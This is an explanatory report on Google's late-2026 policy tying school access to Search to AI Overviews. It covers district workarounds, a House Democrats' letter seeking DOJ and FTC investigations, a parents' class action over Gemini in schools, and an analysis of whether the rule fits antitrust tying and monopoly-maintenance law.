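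The district did not announce the change. Bridie Lee, one of the group's leaders, told the AP that it was "the talk of the playground". Her group asked parents for videos of their children's laptop screens. The videos showed Google results with no AI Overview, and the district then confirmed the change. It said it had suspended the feature temporarily to keep students' experience "age-appropriate and safe", but it did not explain how.

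The AP thought the district had probably used another company's tool. *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) also cites reports of a third-party app. Fairfax County, Virginia, has reportedly developed a plug-in that does the same job.

So Google Search remains usable when a district removes the AI Overviews, and the strongest version of Google's claim is wrong. The weaker version, that separation would be difficult to offer as a regular product, is harder to judge from outside. A tool that removes the Overviews may stop working whenever Google redesigns the page. Depending on how the tool works, its maker may also be able to see what children search for. A large district can find or build such a tool more easily than a small one with a single person looking after all its computers. Google would have none of these problems, because it controls the page.

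Google has itself offered a results page without AI summaries. In May 2024, when it brought AI Overviews to the American public, it added a "Web" filter to Search that showed only links. Users had to choose the filter for each search, so it was no substitute for a setting that a school could lock.

Guided Learning is further evidence that Google could offer students Search without AI Overviews. To run it, Google has to recognize a student account and change what the AI does for that student. If Google can give students a lesson in place of an answer, it can very probably turn off the AI response altogether. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, told Gould it was "simply not credible" that Google could not provide Search without AI Overviews. Her expertise is in law, not software, but the example of Los Angeles largely proves her right on this technical point. She also believes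 the policy breaks antitrust law, which is a separate question.

Google may have a better argument about cost. It would have to build and test a separate version of Search for schools, and that version would get more expensive to maintain as the company puts more AI into its main product. A company can reasonably decide that this isn't worth the money, but that is a choice about its product, and schools can ask it to choose differently. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman, made much the same argument when he called the policy "a product choice that Google is making".

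### The reactions in November

Google's strongest point is that it isn't making any school use AI. A district can leave all the products off, turn on the ones it wants and change its mind later. For the three Gemini products, this is close to what critics of the August rollout had asked for. Google has also defended the AI in Search on its merits, telling Education Week in July that it was "an incredibly useful way for kids and teens to learn". Common Sense Media's own finding that 75% of children already use AI when they search for information gives Google some support, since keeping it out of class doesn't stop children from using it elsewhere.

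New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, objected on X that Google was "trying to use its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools". He added, "No corporation should have the power to dictate how we teach our children." Nicole Brownstein, a spokesperson for the city's education officials, said they were contacting Google to discuss the change and still working out how it would affect search in schools.

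"Force" is too strong a word if only Search is affected, because New York can refuse the AI and use another search engine. But the city also depends on Google for Classroom, Docs and more than a million Chromebooks. Google didn't threaten to restrict those in its announcement, though a district that sees it attach a condition to one product may reasonably worry about the others.

Naveed Hasan, a member of the panel that votes on New York's education contracts, wants the city to reconsider how it handles companies that "change their features mid contract". He suggested writing limits into the contracts, which could work well for Classroom and Docs. Limiting Search this way would be harder because it is an Additional Service, so New York would first have to get Google to add it to the agreement.

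In Los Angeles, school board member Kelly Gonez called the announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage", according to Merod. She said the timing was "not coincidental", since it came after the country's two largest districts had restricted AI. The timing fits Google's account equally well, because the moratoriums would have been the strongest sign yet that schools wanted more control.

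Parents who campaign against AI in schools objected in similar terms. Lee called Google's move "corporate overreach into public schools". Kelly Clancy, the New York parent who wants a total ban, accused Google of trying to create "a captive audience of students". The Guardian, quoted in Slashdot's *Parents and Teachers Decry Google Pledge To Yank Search* (2026), reported criticism from parents and teachers across the country.

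Some of the anger predates the rule. In July, Justin Reich of MIT told PBS that Google had asked schools to trust it when selling them its machines and software, and had then added AI Overviews without asking anyone. Kordeliski said a couple of searches are enough to turn up "some really bad information", and students who use an AI Overview then have the extra work of finding its mistakes. Guided Learning might not fix that, because a step-by-step lesson can contain the same mistakes.

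### Why Google might want this

Google says it acted because schools wanted more control. Many observers didn't believe this was the whole reason, and Carrillo (2026) collected some of the rival theories for NPR in *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?*

The most common theory is that Google had a commercial motive. *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a critic of education technology who said Google was pushing harder to get people to use AI, which made sense as business, but asked, "But from a pure learning angle, why?" TechSpot saw the decision as an attempt to draw students to Gemini from the more popular ChatGPT. Bores called it "profit maximizing".

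If so, the profit is probably some way off. TechSpot also reports that Google acknowledged on its latest earnings call that chatbot-style search earns less than traditional search, and that shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell by roughly 10% afterward. Google would have little reason to push people toward the AI version if it wanted to make the most money from Search this year. It might accept lower earnings now if it expected children to keep the habits they form at school, as Clancy's phrase about a captive audience implies. It is also plausible that Google did not want to maintain two versions of Search. The evidence so far consists of guesses by people outside the company.

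### Schools look for another search engine

By 12 November, Chicago's school system had told Google that it would rather lose Search than accept the AI, according to TechSpot's *Chicago schools tell Google they'd rather lose Search* (2026). The AP reported that by late November other districts were looking at rival search engines, and some were considering dropping Google's products entirely unless the company gave them a permanent way to avoid the AI.

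Changing search engines is technically simple, because an administrator can set the default engine on every Chromebook the district manages. Ross points out that checking the replacement is harder. A district has to find out what AI the new engine includes, what the engine does with students' data and whether it works with the school's other systems. A district considering DuckDuckGo, for instance, would want to know whether it can turn off the AI for all its students and stop them from turning it back on in the settings.

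Clancy wants schools to use the chance to teach children "the fundamentals of research", and to spend some of the money on libraries and books. A sixth grader who knows how to use an encyclopedia and a library catalog can find out what mitochondria do without a search engine. Those tools would be a poor substitute for a search engine when a high school student is researching last month's election.

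Other districts may prefer to keep Google and remove the AI themselves. By early December, software companies were competing to sell them a way to do it, according to Altavena. Merod described Google's rule as still in place on 1 December, four weeks after the announcement, and the company had not offered schools a version of Search without AI. Google has promised more details in the coming months, and these districts most need to know whether a school that turns Search on may keep hiding AI Overviews. If Google permits that, a district with the right software can keep using Search without lifting its ban on AI, but if Google blocks the software, Los Angeles will have to choose between Search and its moratorium.

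## 1 December 2026: House members ask for a federal investigation as parents sue

On 1 December, four weeks after Google announced the Search rule, House Democrats Becca Balint of Vermont, Greg Casar of Texas and Pramila Jayapal of Washington led nearly 40 members of Congress in asking the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate the company. The three also wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, telling him to let students use Search without AI. In Marshall, Texas, eight parents filed a class action asking a federal judge to order Google to remove Gemini from its school products entirely.

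### What the members want from each agency

The members wrote one letter to both agencies but asked each for different things. The letter's main passages appear in *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation* (2026), a story from the conservative site Townhall that the radio station WCBM republished.

The members asked the Justice Department to find out whether Google is exploiting its "search monopoly" to give its AI products a lasting hold on the market, and whether it is also trying to "shield that monopoly from competitors". In 2024, a federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, in a case the department had brought.

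The charge about AI products is that schools want Search, Google will give it to students only with AI included, and so Google's AI reaches children whose schools might have preferred another company's AI or none. The charge about protecting the search monopoly is that people now ask chatbots many questions they once typed into a search engine, so the company that dominates search has a reason to make sure children get used to its own AI.

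Schools' reactions in November cast some doubt on this second charge. Chicago told Google it would rather lose Search than accept the AI, and other districts began looking at rival search engines. Losing customers to competitors would weaken Google's monopoly. The policy could still protect it if most districts accept the AI, and a small district with nobody to check a replacement search engine probably will.

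The members made a broader request to the FTC, urging it to "use all available tools" to investigate the effect of large technology companies on students, whether the companies have engaged in "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and possible violations of data privacy protections. The "unfair or deceptive" wording comes from the part of Section 5 that protects consumers. The members seem to have left competition mainly to the Justice Department and asked the FTC to examine the effects on children and their data.

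An investigation of "Big Tech" could cover Google, Microsoft and other companies. That makes sense if the concern is AI in schools generally, but it would be slow. In December 2020, the FTC ordered social media and video companies to report on their practices, and it didn't publish its findings until September 2024. Google expects the Search rule to start in early 2027. Congress might learn a lot about AI and students from a similar FTC study, but the findings would come too late to help a district decide what to do about Search this winter.

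Balint and Casar named the Justice Department rather than the FTC in the titles of their press releases, which Targeted News Service carried. The emphasis is understandable because they asked that department about the Search rule. The release describes the rule too broadly, as cutting off Search for schools that "disable AI use for students", when a school that refuses only the Gemini chatbot would keep Search.

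### The members who signed

WCBM puts the number of members at "nearly 40", and Common Dreams describes them as Democrats. Forty would be fewer than one in five House Democrats. No Republican is known to have joined them, although a Republican, Josh Hawley, led the October letter from the Senate.

The three leaders sit on the most relevant committees. The letterhead of a September letter about AI from the House Committee on Education and Workforce (2026) lists Casar among the minority members. He also chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and earlier in 2026 he asked for the heads of the largest AI companies to testify under oath about a series of security incidents, according to The Next Web.

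Balint and Jayapal are on the Judiciary Committee, which oversees the Justice Department and handles antitrust bills. Jayapal has pressed the department about Google before. In September 2025, Rep. Jayapal's office (2025) published a statement by the chairs of the Monopoly Busters Caucus, a group of House members, who called the penalties in the search case a slap on the wrist and urged the department and the states to appeal. So more than a year before the Search rule existed, she already thought Google was being treated too leniently. She may still be right about the rule, but the letter came from people who already had a view of the company.

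The signers only partly trust the officials they are asking for help. According to ABC News' *Key House Democrats demand Bondi cease tracking Epstein files search history* (2026), Jayapal accused Attorney General Pam Bondi in February of "spying" on her search history while she read files at the department. There is more agreement on antitrust. In an opening statement to a Judiciary subcommittee, Balint said that President Trump's appointees at both agencies supported strong enforcement, and she contrasted them with the committee's Republicans. Yet the committee's Democrats said that hearing was about Trump's "corruption of antitrust enforcement".

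Google has more reason to take the members seriously than it would if it considered only how few they are. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats take control of both chambers, and gain the power to subpoena, on 3 January 2027. Balint, Casar and Jayapal will still need a committee chair's agreement to compel Google to produce anything, but the chair will then be a Democrat. Some incoming members elected in November also wrote to Google on 1 December, according to Targeted News Service, so the complaint already has supporters in the next Congress.

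### Guided Learning and the "guinea pigs"

The members also objected to Guided Learning, Google's step-by-step tutor. According to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, they wrote that Google appeared to be using its dominance in search to "leap-frog the many other competitors offering AI tutoring". They said it was doing this by forcing Guided Learning into Google Classroom. They added that Google "freely admits" it is still refining the feature, and that it is therefore "using taxpayer dollars to treat K-12 students as guinea pigs".

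The argument about competitors seems to conflate the AI in Search with Gemini in Classroom. The Search rule requires a school that uses Search to accept its AI, and Google planned to pilot Guided Learning there in November. Gemini in Classroom has a separate switch, which a school can leave off and still use Search, so the rule could force Guided Learning on schools only through Search.

That could still hurt companies that sell AI tutors. A district whose students already have a step-by-step tutor in Search at no extra charge may decide not to pay for Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, even if Khanmigo is better. The Justice Department could find out whether this has begun to happen by asking the companies about contracts they have lost, though it may be too early for them to have lost any.

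The link to public money is probably indirect. Google gives schools the basic edition of its classroom software free, while taxpayers pay for the Chromebooks, the staff who manage them and the lesson time students spend using the software. Those costs are not a public payment to Google for testing Guided Learning.

Every company that sells software to schools keeps changing it after students start to use it. Google said it would try Guided Learning in Search at selected schools and expand it after hearing from teachers, which is more careful than switching it on everywhere over the summer. The members' complaint about students being guinea pigs would be stronger if Google were using records of children's lessons to improve the product without their parents' agreement, or if nobody were checking whether the students learned anything. Google could settle both points by publishing the pilot's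 terms and results.

Guided Learning is also an odd feature to single out, because tutors that hold back the answer have done better in trials than chatbots that give it. Even half-finished, it may well be better for a student than the finished ordinary chatbot. The members' complaint makes more sense as one about competition, since a good free tutor from Google threatens rivals more than a bad one.

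### The letter to Pichai

Balint, Casar and Jayapal wrote to Pichai separately, demanding that Google "allow students access to search without requiring AI capability". This was the most modest remedy proposed that day. It would let schools refuse AI without losing Search, while schools that want Gemini could keep it.

Google has said that it can't remove the AI from Search. Los Angeles had removed AI Overviews from its students' search results two weeks earlier, so at least one district already had a rough version of what the members were asking for. Some Google staff have petitioned the company against the condition, according to The Next Web's *Parents sue Google to force Gemini out of US classrooms* (2026).

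The three members also asked what data Google's education tools collect about their users, and how Google protects students from "cognitive decline, emotional dependence, and depressed academic performance". They asked the second question specifically about Gemini, Gemini Notebook, AI Mode and AI Overviews.

Naming the search features made sense because the senators' October letter had focused on classroom tools and Common Sense Media had rated the AI in Search as the riskier product.

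The question about safeguards is easier for Google to answer than the senators' question, which was whether its AI had ever missed signs that a student was suicidal. Google can give the House members a list of design features, much as it did with reporters in October, without saying how often those features fail. House members could usefully follow up by asking how many school accounts Gemini showed its crisis panel to last year, and what Google's own tests found about conversations where Gemini should have shown the panel but didn't.

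The question about data may draw a more informative answer. Common Sense Media credited the school version of Gemini with strong privacy protections, so Google may have a good answer. But Search is an Additional Service, outside Google's agreement with the school. A parent would want to know whether Google handles a question typed into AI Mode on a school laptop the same way as one typed into the Gemini app.

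The senators had given Google 12 days to reply. No deadline for the House letter has come to light.

### The parents' class action

Faisal reports that the parents are suing Google, its parent company Alphabet and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, for themselves and for 11 children. The families live in California, Georgia, Illinois, Indiana, New York, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania and Texas. The parents also want to represent other families in the same position through a class action, which a judge must first approve. Their lawyers put the number of those families in the millions.

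The parents' lawyers come from four organizations, listed in Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026). McKool Smith is a large trial firm with an office in Marshall. The EdTech Law Center and the Social Media Victims Law Center exist to sue technology companies over harm to young users. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, helped bring the first lawsuits against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters.

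The complaint runs to 146 pages and ten counts. According to Faisal, the claims include:

- a civil rights claim under Section 1983, a federal law that people mostly use to sue public officials, based on the parents' constitutional right to due process;
- product liability, on the grounds that Google designed its products badly and failed to warn people of the danger;
- negligence and invasion of privacy;
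- a claim under California's law on companion chatbots;
- for the Texas students only, a claim under that state's law against deceptive trade practices.

Meetali Jain, who runs Tech Justice Law, called the lawsuit "fundamentally" a civil rights case. The civil rights claim seems to start from the fact that parents can choose which apps a child has at home but have much less say over a laptop that the school requires. Because Google is a private company, the parents will have to tie its actions to the authority of the public schools.

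The California claim raises the same problem as Hawley's bill on AI companions, because Gemini in a school account doesn't clearly count as a companion. The parents would have to persuade the court that this depends on how children use it.

The parents' lawyers accuse Google of using its "monopoly position in the education space", which covers laptops and classroom software, though Faisal does not name antitrust among the claims. Google's hold on schools is probably strongest in those products, but no judge has ruled that it has a monopoly in school technology. The House members wrote instead about Google's monopoly in search, which a court has already found.

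### Can a school really turn Gemini off?

Google responds to much of this by saying that schools decide, but the parents say schools can't, because Google has put Gemini in too many places. The Next Web lists some of the places named in the complaint: a dedicated key on Chromebook keyboards, a button in the corner of the screen, and Gmail, Docs and Classroom. The parents say that administrators struggle to find all the switches and that some learned of changes from the press.

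Independent evidence supports this. Michael Martin, the Ohio principal, learned about the Gemini tab in Classroom that way. The settings for the tab and for AI Overviews were also complicated enough that someone who manages a small district's laptops alongside other jobs could easily have missed one.

Google has promised to turn off Search and three Gemini products by default, which the parents call insufficient. Google did not name Gmail, Docs or the Chromebook keyboard. It isn't clear how much AI students under 18 can reach through these today, but anyone will be able to check once the new defaults take effect. The parents are right if a sixth grader in a district that has turned nothing on can press the Gemini key and get a chatbot, but this part of their case is much weaker if the key does nothing.

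### The parents' evidence of harm

The parents allege that Google is "catalyzing mass cognitive decline" among schoolchildren, which goes well beyond the evidence. Students who used the plain chatbot in the Turkish trial learned less than their classmates, but that is not the same as losing abilities they already had. The parents have better support for their narrower claim that Gemini makes cheating effortless.

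They also cite KORA, a test of how safely AI models deal with children. According to The Next Web, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 24% on it, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 73% and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 70%. GPT-6 Astra is much newer than Gemini 3 Flash, so comparing the two is not quite fair. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is slightly older than Gemini 3 Flash, and both are among their companies' smaller, cheaper models, so neither age nor size explains the 46-point gap between them.

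How much that gap matters for schools depends on which version of Gemini KORA tested. Google applies stricter content rules to users under 18, so a test without those rules would make the school product look worse than it is. The comparison also makes Anthropic look a little better than it should, since Anthropic doesn't let minors use Claude. Still, of the three companies, Google is the one offering its chatbot to schoolchildren of every age, so it ought to have the best score.

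The parents point to DeepMind research warning of "intellectual deskilling" and to a memo in which, they say, Pichai told staff that "things will go wrong" as Google launched its first chatbot, to show that Google knew of the risks. The research is the stronger evidence because it describes the kind of harm the parents allege and came from the company's own laboratory. The memo proves very little, because Google launched that chatbot in 2023, two years before it opened the Gemini app to school users of every age, and because expecting a new product to have faults doesn't amount to admitting that it will harm schoolchildren.

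The eight parents are making a claim about a whole generation, and they have much less evidence for it than there is in the suit a family filed in early November over a 13-year-old girl's mental health crisis, which set off protests by parents in several cities. That family has to show what Gemini did to one child, and it has thousands of messages as evidence.

### What the parents want, and what the lawmakers want

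The parents want the court to declare Google's conduct unlawful and order the company to "eliminate" Gemini from its school products, including Chromebooks, the Workspace programs and Search for K-12 students. They are not asking for money. They also propose 11 alternatives in case the judge won't order Gemini's removal. One would turn Gemini off by default and require verifiable parental consent to turn it on. Another would let schools turn off the AI features in Search, and a third would stop Google from requiring users to accept AI in order to use Search.

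The last two are very close to what the House members asked of Pichai. If Google offered schools a version of Search without AI, it would meet the members' demand in that letter, but the parents would still be suing for the rest of what they seek.

The main order the parents want would remove Gemini from every school in the country, even those whose teachers and families want to keep it, though students could still use it on their own phones. Schools could keep Gemini under the House members' demand.

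The parental consent option is more reasonable, though it would be awkward in practice. A teacher could not assign the class an exercise that used Gemini if a third of the parents had refused or never returned the form. But schools already ask permission for museum trips, and a family that objects to the chatbot today can refuse it only by persuading the whole district. Since the tool is optional, the inconvenience of unsigned forms seems acceptable.

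The House members and the parents therefore disagree about who should decide whether students use Google's AI at school. The members' letter to Pichai would leave that to schools. The parents want a judge to decide for everyone or, failing that, each family to choose. The members' request to the FTC is closer to the parents' concerns, because after investigating how AI affects students, the agency could conclude that some of these products don't belong even in schools that want them.

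None of this is likely to happen quickly. Unless the judge grants a temporary order, the Search rule will probably take effect before the court has decided much.

### Google's reply

Google responded to the lawsuit the same day. It told the Associated Press that it builds tools "designed to support classroom learning", not to maximize screen time. It said schools control how their students use its products and can restrict access or set "digital curfews". The company also said it aims to help students build understanding and critical thinking, and that it would review the parents' claims.

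The point about control fairly answers the claim that Google has left schools no choice about the Gemini chatbot. It doesn't meet the parents' objection, because they don't accept that the school should have the final say. It also doesn't help a district that wants search results without AI summaries, because a digital curfew only controls when students can use their laptops.

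## Whether the allegations fit antitrust, consumer protection and privacy law

The House members asked the Justice Department to investigate Google, which the department has already defeated in court. The 2024 ruling against Google's search monopoly would help any new case, but it was about the deals that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. A district that wants search results without AI has a different complaint, which doesn't fit antitrust law very well.

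### The search case and the appeals

Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled on 5 August 2024 that Google had broken Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against monopolization. Having a monopoly is legal, but Google illegally kept its monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results by sharing ad revenue with browser makers, device makers and others on condition that they made Google their exclusive default search engine. The court found that these deals shut rivals out of a substantial share of the market, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026).

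Mehta decided on the remedies in September 2025. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, or to order a sale of Android that would have depended on later events, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains. He banned Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors and let them show its search results. After the two sides had argued about the wording for three months, he signed the final judgment on 5 December 2025. It took effect 60 days later and lasts six years, until February 2032.

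Google gave notice on 16 January 2026 that it would appeal the search monopoly ruling and asked the court to put the ruling on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). The Justice Department and a group of states appealed in February. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that they want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing ad revenue with Apple and others. Google wants the whole verdict thrown out, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

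The court had not yet scheduled oral argument as of 21 October, according to the government's final brief, filed that day. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Even if the judges agreed to that date, they probably wouldn't decide the appeal before the Search rule starts in early 2027.

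The appeal matters to schools because the House letter's argument starts from Google's "search monopoly". If the appeals court ruled that Google has no such monopoly, the Justice Department would have to prove one from scratch. If the court ruled only that the default deals were lawful, the finding that Google dominates search could survive.

### Could the existing judgment help schools?

One clause of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) seems at first to address this dispute directly. It bars Google from licensing Google Play "or any other Google application" on condition that the other party distributes, displays or uses a Google generative AI product on a device sold in the United States.

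Mehta explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that AI chatbots had become a serious threat to search engines since the case began, and that he wanted to stop Google from using its power in search to win the chatbot market as well. Google had proposed looser limits for its AI products, but Mehta pointed out that the proposal's wording would have let Google require a business partner to distribute Gemini in order to get Google Maps.

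Two of his decisions would help a school. His definition of an AI product includes any "feature" that uses generative AI, if one of its main functions is to answer questions on a wide range of topics from public information. AI Mode plainly fits, and AI Overviews probably do. He also refused to limit the ban to written agreements, because a refusal to deal unless the partner accepts a condition is "as pernicious as conditional deals committed to writing". So Google couldn't defend the Search rule by saying it is company policy rather than a contract term.

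Unfortunately for schools, the judgment excludes Chromebooks, including New York City's 1.3 million. It defines a device as a phone, tablet, laptop or desktop, but excludes any that runs ChromeOS, the Chromebook operating system. Mehta accepted Google's arguments that the government had never challenged its agreements with Chromebook makers and that the Chrome browser is a necessary part of a Chromebook. Those arguments have little to do with AI summaries in search results, but the exclusion applies to the whole judgment.

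A district that uses Windows laptops, iPads or MacBooks would avoid that problem, but the clause is about licensing an application, and a school that lets students open Google.com in a browser isn't obviously licensing anything. The judgment also distinguishes Google Search, the web service, from the Google Search app for phones. A lawyer could argue that an administrator who turns on Search for student accounts is taking a license to a Google application, but the argument is weak because Mehta was dealing with contracts between Google and the companies that make phones and browsers.

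A different clause comes close to what schools want. It lets Google put Search, Assistant and its AI products in a single software package if the company licensing them can turn off the ones it declines. The clause is about app packages, so it doesn't bind Google here. But it would be a useful model for a settlement, because Google could keep combining its products and customers could turn off the ones they don't want.

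Only the Justice Department and the states can ask the judge to enforce the judgment. A school can't sue Google for breaking it, but can complain to Google's compliance officer, and the company then has 30 days to resolve or reject the complaint. The school can also complain to the Technical Committee, a panel of five experts who must investigate the complaints they receive. The committee can inspect Google's source code, so its members could find out how hard it would be to take the AI out of Search, but they would have to keep what they learned confidential.

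They could also ask the judge to change his order, which he kept the power to do. He would probably want a lot of new evidence. He had already rejected a general ban on Google favoring its own products, partly because the government had never argued that Google broke the law by making its search engine the default in its own browser.

### Would the Search rule count as tying?

If the judgment doesn't cover schools, the Justice Department would need a new case, and the obvious theory is tying: making one product available only to customers who also take another. The leading modern case is *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984), in which a hospital required its surgery patients to use one firm's anesthesiologists. The government would have to show four things:

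1. Search and the AI are separate products.
2. Google has market power in search.
3. Google supplies Search only on condition that the school takes the AI.
4. The condition affects a substantial amount of trade in AI products.

Two products that work closely together can still count as separate if enough customers want to choose them separately. The Supreme Court treated anesthesia as separate from a hospital's other services, even though nobody wants it without an operation, because patients and surgeons often chose the anesthesiologist themselves.

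Schools clearly want search separately from generative AI. New York and Los Angeles both used Google Search for research while restricting generative AI, and the new rule "eliminates that combination" for school-managed accounts, according to an Al Landes article quoted in *Google Ties Search in Schools to Gemini* (Tsai, 2026). During the search case, the government's lawyer called search and generative AI "different but overlapping products". Google could answer that courts also look at what competitors sell, and that its main rival, Microsoft, has built its own AI into Bing. The schools probably have the better argument that the products are separate, though a judge who considered the whole public rather than just schools might disagree.

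Market power would be easier to prove. Judge Mehta found that Google handled about nine in ten American searches in 2020. Google would reply, with some justification, that this was before ChatGPT and that people now have many other ways to get a question answered. But its share of ordinary web search would still give the government a strong start.

The condition is the easiest of all, because Google announced it.

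The difficulty is showing an effect on trade in AI products. Herbert Hovenkamp, whose antitrust treatise Mehta cites repeatedly, addressed this dispute two days after Google announced the rule. *Will Antitrust Law Force Google to Provide Search Without AI?* (2026), published in his newsletter The Monopoly Problem, argues that a tie harms competition when it makes buyers take the seller's version of something they would have got from a rival. The schools in the news want no AI in their search results, so no rival has lost a customer.

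He compares them to a cable subscriber who has to pay for 230 channels but wants only 10. She may well be worse off, but she wasn't going to buy the other 220 from anyone else. In *Jefferson Parish* itself, the Supreme Court said that when a buyer wouldn't have bought the second product elsewhere, "there can be no adverse impact on competition".

This is a serious problem for the House members' case. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, believes the rule breaks antitrust law, but anyone who takes that view has to identify a competitor it harms.

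Hovenkamp accepts that a school that wanted a different company's AI in search might have a claim under the right conditions. An example would be a district that has chosen Khanmigo as its only AI tutor and wants plain search results alongside it, but no longer wants to pay for Khanmigo once its students have Google's AI for free.

But the rule does not prevent the district from buying Khanmigo or using it in every class. The government's case is harder to make because the districts with the strongest complaint about the AI cannot name a rival supplier, and a district that prefers a rival can still use it. To win, the government would need evidence that Google's free AI takes a significant number of school customers from competitors, so testimony from AI companies would help more than testimony from angry parents.

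### What the Microsoft case changed

Software makes tying harder to prove. In the 1990s Microsoft built its Internet Explorer browser into Windows, and the trial judge ruled this an illegal tie without weighing its benefits. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the appeals court in Washington, which is also hearing the Google appeal, sent the tying claim back to the lower court to have those benefits weighed.

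The judges thought the usual test for separate products relied too much on how customers had bought them in the past. When a company first combines two programs, customers are still used to getting them separately, so a court applying the test could condemn the combination before anyone knew whether it was better. The judges decided that for software like Windows, on which other programs run, a court must weigh the harm to competition against the benefits of the combination. The government dropped its tying claim soon afterward.

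The ruling strictly covers only operating systems, but the judges' reasoning also fits Google Search well. Most search companies are adding AI to their results, and a court would be reluctant to stop that before it was clear what users preferred.

Another part of the same ruling is more favorable to schools. The judges still held Microsoft liable under Section 2 for leaving Internet Explorer out of the Windows tool for removing programs, and for mixing the browser's code with that of Windows so that deleting the browser could damage the system. Microsoft gave no good reason for either design choice. The judges excused a third, which sometimes opened Internet Explorer even if the user preferred another browser, because Microsoft offered technical reasons that the government failed to rebut.

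Preventing schools from turning off AI Overviews looks a lot like preventing computer makers from removing a browser. Google's technical reasons for the restriction also seem weak, now that Los Angeles has removed the summaries and kept the links.

The comparison fails on harm to rivals. Computer makers that were stuck with Internet Explorer didn't want the cost of supporting a second browser, so they were less likely to install Netscape, its main competitor. A school that is stuck with AI Overviews can add another AI tool without similar difficulty. A school that refuses AI Overviews will look for another search engine.

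### Monopoly maintenance

The allegations in the House letter fit Section 2 better than tying law. To prove monopoly maintenance, the government must show that a company has monopoly power and has kept it by shutting out competitors, not just by having a better product. Under the Microsoft ruling, the government must first show harm to competition. The company can then offer a legitimate reason for its conduct, and the government must either rebut that reason or show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

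The members made two charges, and the law treats them differently. The first is that Google is using its search monopoly to entrench its AI products. The Supreme Court said in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that using a monopoly in one market to get ahead in another violates Section 2 only if the company is dangerously likely to monopolize the second market. Google's lawyers told Mehta that the company "doesn't have market power in Gemini", and ChatGPT is still more popular than Gemini.

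Some of Google's critics think that is changing. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, filed a brief in the appeal arguing that Google is now paying for default positions to dominate AI, just as it did in search (*Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*, 2026). Even if the group is right, its brief concerns payments to companies like Apple and Samsung, and Google isn't paying schools to make Gemini their default.

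The members' second charge, that Google is shielding its search monopoly from competitors, is more promising because the government doesn't have to show that Google is close to monopolizing AI. The government could argue that the Search rule gets children used to Google's AI before they try a rival's, and Mehta has already found that rival chatbots threaten Google Search.

The government wouldn't have to prove that a rival would otherwise have overtaken Google. In the Microsoft case, it was enough that the conduct could reasonably have contributed significantly to keeping the monopoly. The judges didn't want a dominant company to escape liability by crushing its challengers before anyone could know how they would have done.

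The argument is plausible, but Google could get the same result legally by making an AI that children like. The government would have to show that the Search rule itself keeps rivals out. The default deals kept rivals out by giving Google a position that competitors couldn't have, whereas the Search rule pushes some districts toward competitors.

The theory therefore depends on districts that would rather use another company's AI but will accept Google's because they are unwilling to lose Search. Nobody knows how many such districts there are. The Justice Department could find out by demanding records from Google and from the companies that sell AI to schools. An email showing that Google adopted the rule to keep ChatGPT out of classrooms would help explain the rule's likely effect, although bad intentions alone don't prove a violation.

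Winning the case also might not get schools Search without AI, because a judge would have to order something close to a product redesign. Judges dislike supervising such orders for years. Mehta's remedies avoided orders to redesign products, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, described the rule as a sign of "the danger of allowing an unregulated monopolist to control an essential service", according to Alaska Native News' *Critics Hammer Google Plan to Shut Off Search Access for Schools* (2026). American antitrust law rarely makes a company supply a customer on the customer's terms, even when the service is essential. The Supreme Court was especially wary of such duties in *Trinko*. Khan's objection is therefore a better argument for a new law than for a lawsuit under existing law. A legislature could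 require any company that supplies search to schools to include an off switch for AI.

### Google's likely defenses

Google hasn't had to answer an antitrust claim about schools, but it has already made most of its arguments in public. Its best-known argument is that Search with AI is one product. This is weak as a statement about technology, and according to the Landes article, schools that accept AI will even be able to choose between two versions of Search, one of them built around Guided Learning. Google could more easily persuade a judge that it has no duty to build a third version.

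Google could also point out that schools pay nothing for Search, but Judge Mehta found in 2024 that it had a monopoly in general search even though the public uses it free. The argument is stronger for AI Overviews, because courts have usually measured the effect of a tie by what buyers spend on the second product, and schools don't pay extra for AI Overviews. The government would have to measure what competitors lost instead.

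The existence of other search engines is a stronger defense for Google in schools than it was in the main case. Bing and DuckDuckGo were available to everyone in 2024, and Mehta still found a monopoly, largely because most people never change the default on their phone, but a school administrator can change it for a whole district at once. Chicago's refusal to accept the AI was a good way to put pressure on Google, but it also gave Google's lawyers good evidence. The more districts follow Chicago, the harder it will be to show that schools had no real alternative. The government would do better to build its case on small districts that have nobody to vet a replacement.

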